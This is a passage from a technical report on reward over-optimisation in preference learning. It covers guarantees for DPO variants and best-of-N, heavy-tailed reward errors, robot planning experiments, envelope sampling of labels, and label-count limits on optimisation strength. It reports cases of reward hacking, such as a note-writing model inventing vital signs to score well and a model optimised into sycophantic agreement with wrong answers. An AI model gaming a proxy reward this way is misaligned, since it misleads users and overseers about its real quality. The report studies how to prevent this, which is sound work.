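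They proved that, with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, the resulting policy loses more than 0.15 of true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The result covers DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SimPO, at every penalty strength, and χPO when β is at least 3. The 10% is 1/e, roughly the chance that a response expected to appear once appears exactly once, multiplied by the 27% chance that its label is wrong (own calculation). A response with a fixed share of the labels would eventually appear in enough comparisons to outweigh one wrong label. The result doesn't contradict the guarantee for χPO, which assumes that the labelled responses come from the base policy.

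An unlucky label can also make a good response look bad. If the base policy already favours the best response but the only label for that response goes against it, training can make the policy worse. Rashidinejad and Tian proved a loss of more than 0.1 in such a case, again with a probability of about 10%. Ordinary pessimism doesn't solve this problem, because it is only guaranteed to match policies that the labels cover well. Their method therefore also adjusts untrustworthy labels during training, so that they gradually stop affecting the policy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions.

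Another remedy is to have the policy imitate good responses as well as learn from comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three responses and a single label, which prefers *a* to *b* and leaves *c* unlabelled. Any policy that gives *b* zero probability optimises the DPO objective, even one that returns *c* half the time. If the objective also rewards a high probability for response *a*, all the probability moves to *a*. Their bound on regret is of order K² × √(capacity/n), which translates into K⁴ × capacity/ε² labels (own calculation). Huang and colleagues point out that existing guarantees for this combination require the policy class to be convex, a condition that language models don't satisfy, and that the method fails on their four-response example.

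PEPO, the method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), does not require knowing where the responses came from. It splits the labels into separate parts and trains one model on each with a slightly cautious version of DPO. It then favours responses to which every model gives a high probability. An unlucky label affects only one of the models, so the others can still give a low probability to the response that label favours, which stops PEPO from favouring it.

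PEPO's guarantee depends on K only through K(π*), but it covers only finite tables of prompts and responses. The number of labels it requires is of order K(π*) × e^R × |X| × |A|²/ε², where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of responses. For language, |A| would count every possible text, so the bound is uninformative. Barla and colleagues leave the question of general policy classes open.

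Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, and used AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare each trained model with the one it started from. DPO's win rate rose in the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's, with two or three models in the ensemble, rose and levelled off. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, χPO won 70.7%, and DPO with imitation won 69.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out labels was lowest did not select the best version, which also suggests that held-out labels are a poor guide to the optimised policy's quality.

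### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has no separate penalty, so N controls both how many good candidates the method sees and how far it exploits errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by two terms. For rewards of bounded size and leaving out logarithms and constants, they are

K(π*)/N + √N × η.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as π* would give, but the second term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. The best N is of order (K/η)^(2/3), which gives regret of order (K × η²)^(1/3). They proved that best-of-N can't, in general, achieve a better dependence on η.

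If η² shrinks in proportion to capacity/n, best-of-N needs on the order of K × capacity/ε³ labels, even with the ideal N. At ε = 0.05, that is 20 times as many as a method that achieves √K × η needs (own calculations). Best-of-N matches the better rate if no response is much more likely under π* than under the base policy. This is a stronger condition than requiring the ratio to be small on average.

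Their alternative also draws N responses, but it accepts each one with a probability based on the chi-squared formula instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. Its regret is of order √K × η when β is set well. For any fixed β, its performance never falls below a guaranteed level as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while the alternative's accuracy levelled off.

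The table compares the guarantees, all of which require Bradley–Terry labels and bounded rewards. K refers to the policy that the method has to match. The label counts for the two sampling methods are this report's own calculations, which assume that η² shrinks as capacity/n.

| Method | Source | Labels, order only | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | Zhu and colleagues | d/ε², times a coverage term | Linear reward on known features |
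| χPO | Huang and colleagues | K × capacity/ε² | Pairs from the base policy, well-chosen β |
| DPO with imitation | Liu and colleagues | K⁴ × capacity/ε² | Convex policy class |
| PEPO | Barla and colleagues | K × number of prompts × (number of responses)²/ε² | Finite tables only |
| Best-of-N | Huang and colleagues | K × capacity/ε³ | Well-chosen N |
| Sampling with a chi-squared penalty | Huang and colleagues | K × capacity/ε² | Well-chosen β, large enough N |

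### What no method can avoid

Better algorithms can't eliminate the dependence on coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that any method using only labelled pairs from the base policy needs on the order of K/ε² labels in the worst case, where ε is the error in the learned policy's parameters and K measures coverage of the features that determine the reward. In their examples, the target policies are near-uniform and the base policy almost never produces some responses. K can grow as e^R, where R is the distance between the two policies' parameters, so at R = 10 it is about 22,000 (own calculation). If people can label responses from the updated policy, the dependence on ε improves from 1/ε² to log(1/ε).

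A small average error does not by itself prevent a large loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 1 on responses with a base probability of 0.0025 gives a root mean squared error (η) of only 0.05. Huang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any method of selecting responses has a regret of at least ¼ × √K × η, which is 0.25 when K = 400 and η = 0.05 (own calculation).

This is consistent with the positive results, which guarantee low regret only when √K × η is small. If the base policy's rarest response has probability q_min, no policy can have a K above 1/q_min, so a small enough η guarantees low regret for every policy. But for text, the required η is impractically small, because a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a base probability of 10^(−100). A practical guarantee therefore has to limit which policies the optimiser can choose.

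### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy reward that is the sum of the true reward and an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). They proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the true reward has a light tail, the average true reward of these policies is hardly higher than the base policy's.

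For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. About one response in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising the share of such responses to 1% adds 15 to the average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the share of responses that score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds 15, but at a KL divergence of 0.0003 (own calculations). Changing the penalty's strength doesn't help, because the sum Z(x) in the formula for π_β is infinite for every β above zero.

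The coverage coefficient K shows the problem, rising from about 100,000 to 100 million between the same two policies while the KL divergence shrinks (own calculations). A chi-squared penalty would rule out both policies, provided that the errors have a finite variance, as they do here. The guarantees for χPO and related methods avoid the issue by assuming bounded rewards, but capping the scores doesn't make the bounds useful if the cap is very high.

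Kwa and colleagues also show that the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong condition that real reward models seem to violate. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend systematically on the response.

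They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores of the Llama responses were approximately normal. For one of the models, Starling 7B, it was unclear whether the scores of random tokens were heavy-tailed. An adversarial search for high-scoring text found no way to raise Starling's average score much at a small KL divergence. Giving the best text it found as 1% of responses would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results make infinite gains at almost no KL divergence unlikely for models of this kind. They don't rule out ordinary over-optimisation, which can happen without a heavy tail, as Gans's example with three responses shows.

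### Experiments with learned rewards in control

Bakshi and Bose also tested how well held-out accuracy predicts harm when simulated robots plan their movements using rewards learned from preference labels. The base policy was trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner generated 256 variations on that policy's plan, weighted them by exp(β × learned reward) and carried out the first action of the weighted average. It planned with the true simulator, so errors in predicting the robot's movements could not explain a failure.

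Small neural networks learned the rewards from pairs of recorded movements. For each of two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the researchers used 2,000 crowd-sourced labels. For a robot arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate, they used simulated noisy labels or judged the pairs themselves without knowing the true rewards. The table shows the average true reward per episode over 10 to 20 runs. Gentle search means β = 1/3, and hard search means β = 100.

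| Task and labels | Base policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 simulated | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search with a learned reward did worse than the base policy in every row. On Hopper, hard search did harm even with the true reward, so only part of that loss comes from the learned reward. The other tasks give clearer evidence, because the same search helped there with the true reward. On a window-opening task, however, search with a learned reward improved the result with every number of labels tested.

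The reward model with the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, gave the worst result on the drawer. It had learned from a person's labels for 300 pairs. The person could not decide 55 of the pairs, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. When the researchers instead ordered all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never did when they used only the decided pairs in their true order, but it still succeeded 6 times when they dropped 55 random pairs instead. Labels can therefore agree closely with the true ranking on easy pairs and still lack information about the close comparisons that the planner has to make.

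More labels helped hard search on one task but not the other. With 2,000 simulated labels, it scored 948 on the drawer, above the base policy, but only 319 on the plate. More labels also helped best-of-N. With 500 simulated pairs, choosing the best of 16 slightly varied actions was worse on both tasks than taking one such action at random. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-N was better than a random choice at every N tested.

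Held-out accuracy failed to reveal over-optimisation because it did not test the models on the plans the planner was choosing between. The drawer model trained on 500 labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true rewards. The Hopper model did better on the planner's candidates, where its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the true reward, than on the labelled data, where the correlation was 0.08.

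The chi-squared penalty was not enough by itself. At the same β, it raised the hard-search score on HalfCheetah from 262 to 364 but made little difference on the drawer with simulated labels, where the score went from 504 to 480. It worked much better when the researchers first ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates by true reward and used the reward model's accuracy on those pairs to set the penalty's strength. The robot then completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run and kept 86% to 94% of the base policy's reward.

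A real robot would need a person to do that ranking, and a person who shares the reward model's mistakes can't reveal them. When the person who had supplied the drawer labels also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked them. The experiments used small networks and only two human labellers on two tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

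## Choosing whose outputs to label before optimising

A fault that is rare under the base policy may be easy to find in the output of an optimised policy. In the earlier example with q = 0.0001 and βm = 10, the developer would have to label about 30,000 responses from the base policy to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad response, but only three from the optimised policy (own calculations). The developer has to train the optimised policy first, which takes computing time but no labels.

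Labelling only the optimised policy's responses can also miss faults in the proxy. If the proxy overrates several kinds of bad response, optimisation concentrates on the most overrated kind, and the labels reveal little about the others. If the proxy underrates good responses, optimisation moves away from them, and they disappear from the sample. One alternative is to search directly for behaviour with a high proxy reward. Another, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call envelope sampling, is to draw responses from a mixture that covers every policy that optimisation might produce.

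### Covering every policy that might result

In their procedure, people score n outputs drawn from a distribution ρ, the developer uses the scores to correct a judge (a reward model or a language model that scores responses), and the base policy is then optimised against the corrected judge. Let r be the true reward, j the original judge and r̂ the corrected one. For any reward f, let π_f be the policy proportional to π₀ × exp(βf). Regret here means the loss in the KL-penalised objective, with r as the reward. They proved that

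regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(r − r̂).

The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining error on the distribution that people labelled. C is the largest ratio π_f(y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all rewards f on the straight line between r̂ and r. It resembles the coverage coefficient but uses the maximum ratio instead of an average.

The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals KL(π_r̂ ‖ π_r)/β. This divergence is a weighted sum of the variances of r − r̂ under the policies obtained by moving the reward gradually from r̂ to r. Each variance is at most C times the variance under ρ, so after including the weights, the regret is at most βC/2 times the variance under ρ.

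Since r is unknown, the developer has to choose a convex set F of rewards that should contain both r and r̂. C then becomes the worst ratio for any reward in F. For each output, let π̄(y) be the highest probability that any policy π_f with f in F gives it. The envelope distribution is

ρ*(y) = π̄(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of π̄ over all outputs.

With this choice, the worst ratio is Z for every output. No other distribution does better, because the largest value of π̄(y)/ρ(y) is at least its average under ρ, which is Z.

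Gans's three-response example shows the difference at β = 200. Suppose F is the line between the proxy and true rewards. Optimising the true reward almost always gives A, while optimising the proxy gives A 31% of the time and C 69%. So π̄ is 1 for A, 0.69 for C and almost 0 for B, and Z = 1.69. About 59% of envelope samples are A and 41% are C. The worst ratio is 1.69 for the envelope, 3.2 for the proxy-optimised policy and 34.5 for the base policy (own calculations).

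The envelope minimises C, but the variance in the bound also depends on ρ. The bound alone doesn't determine how many labels are needed to make that variance small.

### The formula and two ways to sample

Dandapanthula and colleagues take F to be all rewards j + u for which u has a variance of at most M² under π_j and differs by at most S between any two outputs. M limits the typical error and S the largest one. If π_j produces an output with probability s, the judge can underrate it, relative to the average of the other outputs, by at most

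m(s) = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S),

which gives

π̄(y) = s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−β × m(s))).

For each output, the envelope π̄ is how often the optimised policy would produce it if its score were raised as far as the assumption allows and all other scores stayed the same. With β = 2, M = 1 and S = 2, π̄ is 0.98 for an output with s = 0.5 and 0.36 for one with s = 0.01 (own calculations). The envelope therefore resembles π_j but gives much more weight to outputs that π_j rarely produces. Without the limit S, it would be spread almost evenly over an enormous number of rare texts.

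The simplest way to sample from the envelope is to draw outputs from π_j and keep each with probability exp(−βS) × π̄(y)/s. This needs no further training, but it can reject nearly every output. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, keeping one would take about 240,000 draws. Another way is to train a second policy with a bonus of (1/β) × log(π̄(y)/s) added to the judge's score. The optimal policy for that combined score is exactly the envelope, but the bonus was tested only on problems small enough to list every output. Neither method uses extra labels, because people score only the outputs that are kept.

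The researchers acknowledge that a developer typically can't verify that the true reward lies in F. A developer can estimate M from labels on π_j's outputs, but S limits the error on every possible output, including those never sampled. The simulations set M and S using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

### A hundred rare faults

The label counts come from a simpler model with one good output and k bad ones. The bad outputs are equally likely under the base policy, with total probability q. Their true reward is 1 lower than the good output's, but the judge scores them higher by a margin γ. A label reveals an output's exact true reward, which replaces the judge's score for that output only. Optimisation is strong enough that, without correction, the optimised policy would produce a bad output at least half the time.

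The table gives the theorem's bounds for k = 100, q = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, calculated for this report from the formulas.

| Source of labels | Guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ | Formula for n | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Correction fails up to | (k/2q) × log(k/(8 log(1/δ))) | 7,100 |
| Envelope | Correction succeeds from | 2(k + 1) × log(k/δ) | 1,540 |
| Any distribution | Correction fails up to | (k/2) × log(k/(8 log(1/δ))) | 71 |

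Success means that all 100 bad outputs are corrected, and failure means that at least 12 remain uncorrected. With 12 or more uncorrected, the optimised policy at βγ = 10 would produce bad outputs at least 96% of the time (own calculation).

The bound of 71 is weak, since correcting 100 outputs one by one takes at least 100 labels. For a 95% chance of labelling every bad output, the developer needs about 76,000 draws from the base policy or 770 from the envelope. Drawing only bad outputs, each with equal probability, would still take 760 draws (own calculations). The envelope is therefore close to the best possible distribution for independent draws in this model.

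The count grows with k because the correction doesn't generalise from one bad output to another. If one label could correct all the bad outputs, the developer would need 299 labels on outputs from the base policy for a 95% chance of success, while a single label on an output from the envelope would succeed about 98% of the time (own calculations). Without generalisation, the envelope would be impractical for text because it can't distinguish rare harmful outputs from rare harmless ones. In simulations with four bad outputs that the judge overrated by different amounts, removing over 90% of the regret took up to 16 labels with 5 possible outputs, 32 with 9 and 64 with 17.

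The theorem also assumes exact numerical ratings, not preference labels. If each comparison is right 73% of the time, the majority bound from the earlier section on testing gives about 70 comparisons per bad output, or 7,000 in total, to confirm that all 100 are worse than the good one (own calculation). These comparisons would still not measure how much worse they are.

### Clinical notes and sycophantic answers

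The first experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, acted as the judge and scored the notes for completeness. It was instructed to reward documented vital signs, such as blood pressure, so it also rewarded notes that invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the "true" reward, and no physicians took part. After seeing eight assessed notes, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions. The researchers then optimised the small model against the revised judge with DPO.

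The whole procedure was run three times, and 192 notes were assessed for each trained condition. A note counted as a severe fabrication if it contained at least three invented vital signs.

| Notes used to correct the judge | Severe fabrications, 64 updates | Quality, 64 updates | Severe fabrications, 128 updates | Quality, 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 15.1% | 0.589 | 19.8% | 0.563 |
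| Optimised policy | 0.5% | 0.680 | not reported | not reported |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 0.666 | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Before training, the model had a quality score of 0.651 and severe fabrications in 1.6% of notes. Envelope sampling therefore prevented the damage but didn't clearly improve the notes. At 128 updates, its quality score was 0.095 higher than that of base-policy sampling (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). A single run with older models gave a similar result, with severe fabrications in 17.4% of notes after base-policy sampling and 0.2% after envelope sampling.

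Eight notes were enough because each assessment included error counts and written reasons, and the rewritten instructions could generalise. Severe fabrications appear in 1.6% of base-policy notes, so eight of these notes have only about a 12% chance of including one (own calculation). The instructions based on base-policy notes discouraged invention, but they only capped or reduced the score. Those based on envelope notes gave invented numerical vital signs the minimum score in all three runs.

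The envelope did no better than labelling the optimised policy's notes, and 17 of the 24 notes chosen by each method were the same. This is unsurprising, because any complete note has a tiny probability, and the envelope gives nearly equal weight to all sufficiently rare outputs. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the judge's error can't vary by more than 2. But the researchers chose S from between 2 and 256 so that the sampler would keep about 80% of notes, which makes S a tuning setting rather than a realistic limit on the error. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge, which makes software for writing clinical notes and so has a commercial interest in this task.

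In the second experiment, the true reward was known exactly. Qwen3.8-27B chose between a correct and a wrong answer to each of 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested the wrong one. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising at β = 4 against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labelled draws, the error was 33.5% with labels from the base policy, 4.8% with labels from the optimised policy and 2.1% with envelope labels. Labelling all 116 answers took 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the optimised policy and over 14,000 from the base policy.

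Those counts include repeated draws of the same answer. A developer who skipped repeats would need only 116 labels under any method. Even 58 would be enough, because knowing that one of two answers is correct shows that the other is wrong, but the correction rule does not use this. The larger savings apply when good responses vary so much that almost every draw needs its own label, as with long texts.

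### Labelling in rounds

Labelling outputs from the envelope worked clearly better than labelling outputs from the optimised policy in simulations where the judge overrated some bad outputs more than others. The judge gave four equally bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the first made up over 99% of the optimised policy's output (own calculation), so labels from that policy corrected only one fault and hardly reduced the regret. With 64 labels from the envelope, the regret fell from about 4 to below 0.2.

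Repeated rounds of labelling can find such faults one at a time. If the developer corrects the first fault and optimises again, the new policy produces the second bad output 96% of the time. After another correction, it produces the third 49% of the time, and after a third correction only about 5% of its output is bad (own calculations). This method takes few labels, but every round needs another training run.

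Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model as the labeller in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model on the labels and then a new policy. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but most variants gained little after the third, and some remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of combining them. Pooling also gives later reward models more labels, so the improvement doesn't come only from labelling newer responses. Restarting each policy from the base policy was reliable but limited optimisation, while policies that started from earlier optimised ones often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

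Updating the reward model and the policy more often may save many labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both as labels arrived. With Gemma language models, they used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion. Their method also uses the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal, so labelling recent output may explain only part of the saving.

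Uncertainty can help because the usual RLHF loop relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new outputs, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different sampling scheme and proves a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the model's parameters.

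Comparing the latest policy's responses only with each other can hide a fault that nearly all of them share. If 94% of responses are bad, only 11% of random pairs contain one good and one bad response (own calculation). Comparing the latest policy's responses with the base policy's avoids this problem.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method based on such comparisons between policies. The method learns a correction to add to a human-written reward function. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, compares its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and fits a new correction to all the labels collected so far.

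The fitting procedure changes the original reward as little as possible. It discourages corrections to behaviour in pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. In pairs ranked wrongly, it favours lowering the rejected behaviour's score over raising the preferred behaviour's score, because otherwise the correction can overvalue whatever the reference policy does. In a constructed example with N actions, this method finds the best action after one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes N/2 comparisons on average.

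They tested it on four simulated tasks: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid world, visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, and the original reward counts them as watered. In every task but traffic control, the method significantly outperformed all the alternatives in at least one round. Replacing half the comparisons with pairs from the latest policy alone made learning less efficient and less stable.

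Each round used one policy training run and 361, 1,521 or 6,241 simulated preference labels, depending on the task. The researchers compared every sampled behaviour from one policy with every one from the other, so 361 labels covered only 38 behaviours and were not independent. The method failed in the grid world when the original reward was random, but it worked about as well with a random reference policy as with the usual one. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when it was trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. A repaired reward may therefore be safe only at the strength of optimisation used to repair it.

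### Searching for high-scoring behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had earlier looked for faults in a reward model without training a policy in each round. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, they used a model of the environment to construct four kinds of behaviour for a simulated user to label: behaviour that maximised the predicted reward, behaviour with a low predicted reward, behaviour on which several reward models disagreed, and behaviour unlike anything already labelled.

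In a navigation task, the reward model was trained on examples of an agent moving up and to the right to reach a goal, and it wrongly predicted that going further in that direction would earn even more reward. The first reward-maximising queries were in the far corner, beyond the goal, and the user's labels corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it. When the researchers moved the starting point, the resulting agent never entered a dangerous region, while agents trained on labels from real behaviour did so 75% of the time.

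It is less clear whether reward-maximising queries help on their own. In the navigation task, performance suffered without the queries about uncertain behaviour but not without the reward-maximising ones. When the agent started from the same point in training and testing, the full method did no better in that task than labelling real behaviour. In a car-racing game it did better even with the same starting conditions, mostly because the real behaviour was less varied and rarely included unsafe driving. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment, and a search for high scores can produce behaviour too unrealistic for a person to judge. For text, such a search could use labels on strange strings that no optimised policy would produce.

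### Labels and training runs

The table compares how many labels and training runs each approach used in these experiments. The numbers come from different tasks and different kinds of label, so they can't be used to rank the methods by efficiency. The count of training runs includes the run that trains the final policy.

| Outputs labelled | Labels | Policy training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, clinical notes | 8 detailed assessments | 1 |
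| Optimised policy, clinical notes | 8 detailed assessments | 2 |
| Envelope, clinical notes | 8 detailed assessments | 2, or 3 with the bonus method |
| Latest policy in rounds, Wolf and colleagues | 1,000 comparisons per round | 1 per round |
| Latest against reference policy, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round | 1 per round, plus the final run |
| Constructed behaviour, Reddy and colleagues | Ratings of individual steps until the user is satisfied | None, but needs a model of the environment |

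If a developer can do one extra training run, a simple option is to label a mixture of base-policy and optimised responses. This can reveal both good responses that the judge underrates and the fault that optimisation exploits most. But in the simulations with four uneven faults, labelling an equal mixture did not reveal the less overrated faults, and neither did labelling only the optimised policy's output. Finding those faults takes further rounds or a sample that gives more weight to rare responses.

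## Setting how far to optimise with a given number of labels

After training a reward model, a developer has to decide how far to optimise against it. This means choosing N for best-of-N, or a KL budget (the largest allowed KL divergence from the base policy) for a trained policy. Below, D is the KL divergence and s is its square root.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question, using the gold reward model described earlier. As they optimised against each proxy, they recorded the gain in gold score over the base policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

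best-of-N: gain = s × (a − b × s)

reinforcement learning: gain = s × (a − b × log s)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The coefficient a determines how fast the gain rises at first, and b determines how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the proxy being less reliable on responses unlike those in the labelled data.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, a − 2bs = 0 there, so the peak is at s = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). The curve is symmetrical in s, so the whole gain is lost at s = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero when a − b × log s − b = 0. The peak is at s = e^(a/b − 1), its height is b times this s, and the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for instance,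 best-of-N peaks at D = 4, or N = 147, and loses its whole gain at D = 16, or N of about 24 million (own calculations).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. With reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The peak was in almost the same position for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. In Gao and colleagues' setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

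Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models, reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, and also found over-optimisation. The same labels could support more optimisation when they trained five reward models on them and used the lowest of the five scores. With this method, best-of-N showed no decline up to N = 12,500. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and two similar methods.

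### What more labels changed

Gao and colleagues' reward models, whatever their size, predicted held-out labels hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels. Beyond that threshold, they all improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger reward models usually gave better gold scores, but they needed nearly as many labels to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to the setup.

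Training longer on the same labels barely lowered the reward model's loss. A model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a log-loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 labels lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different labels took the same number of training steps as those four passes but lowered the loss to 0.655. Extra passes did not improve the gold score after optimisation, while new labels improved it substantially.

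More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on n. They did work out what their reinforcement learning formula implies if the developer collects fresh labels and trains a new reward model in each of k rounds. If a and b stay the same and the distances s add up across rounds, the gain becomes

s × (a − b × log(s/k)).

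The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high (own calculation). This can hold only for small k. In the experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, most variants gained little after the third round.

### A limit set by the number of labels

Aouad and colleagues supply a law for n. They treat optimisation as choosing one response from a large collection. The true rewards of the responses are independent and normally distributed, and it is convenient to measure them in standard deviations from their mean. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, the overlap parameter. A higher p means that labels collected for one prompt are more often useful for another. The base policy chooses without any knowledge of the rewards, so its average reward is zero. The optimised policy can use n labels, on pairs chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Its gain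 then satisfies

gain ≤ √(2 × min{D, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound comes from the KL budget and uses a standard result called the entropy inequality. For any quantity f, its average under the optimised policy is at most D plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Let f be t times the true reward, for some positive number t. The base policy's rewards are normal, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²/2), and

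t × gain ≤ D + t²/2, or gain ≤ D/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2D), which gives a gain of at most √(2D).

The second bound comes from the labels. A set of n comparisons includes at most 2n different responses. Any other response still has an expected reward of zero, so choosing it gains nothing. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the highest reward among the labelled responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none of them has a positive reward. On average, at most 2pn labelled responses suit the prompt. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × reward) over those responses,

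E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pn × e^(t²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pn) × e^(t²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, e^(t × E[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pn)/t + t/2,

and the same minimisation as before gives √(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

The second bound depends only on the number of labelled responses. It would hold even if every label revealed the exact true rewards of both responses, so the same limit applies to noisy and perfect labels. The reward model's capacity, which dominates the bounds on learning a reward, does not appear in this bound.

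### A design that comes close to the limit

To show that the law has the right order, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2n) responses and compare every pair once, which uses up the n labels. If the labels are free of noise, they reveal the full ranking. The policy then draws about e^D of the ranked responses that suit the prompt, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the best one. This is best-of-N with a perfect ranking, and its KL divergence is at most D. The best of N normal rewards is about √(2 log N) on average for large N, so the gain approaches

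√(2 × min{D, log(p√(2n))}).

With noisy labels, the design ranks each response by the share of comparisons it wins. The reward lost to ranking mistakes approaches zero as n grows.

For a fixed p and very large n, log(p√(2n)) is about half of log(1 + 2pn), so the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of at most √2. For small p, they can differ by much more. The guarantee for this design requires p√(2n) to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million labels when p = 0.001 (own calculation).

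The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pn). Once pn is large, ten times as many labels raise the budget by about 2.3 for any p. For best-of-N, that means multiplying N by ten. In the all-pairs design, the useful budget grows only half as fast, so the theory determines the growth rate only to within a factor of two.

Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget that grows faster than this risks over-optimisation, but their theorem shows only that the extra budget brings no benefit. The proxy in their proof is each response's expected true reward given the labels. For every policy, the average proxy reward therefore equals the average true reward, so a larger budget can't reduce the true reward, and the gain levels off. The true reward can fall only if the proxy has systematic errors, as ordinary reward models do.

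### The bound in numbers

The table gives the limit for two label counts and two values of p. The third column shows the KL budget beyond which the bound stops rising, and the fourth shows the N at which best-of-N reaches that divergence. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

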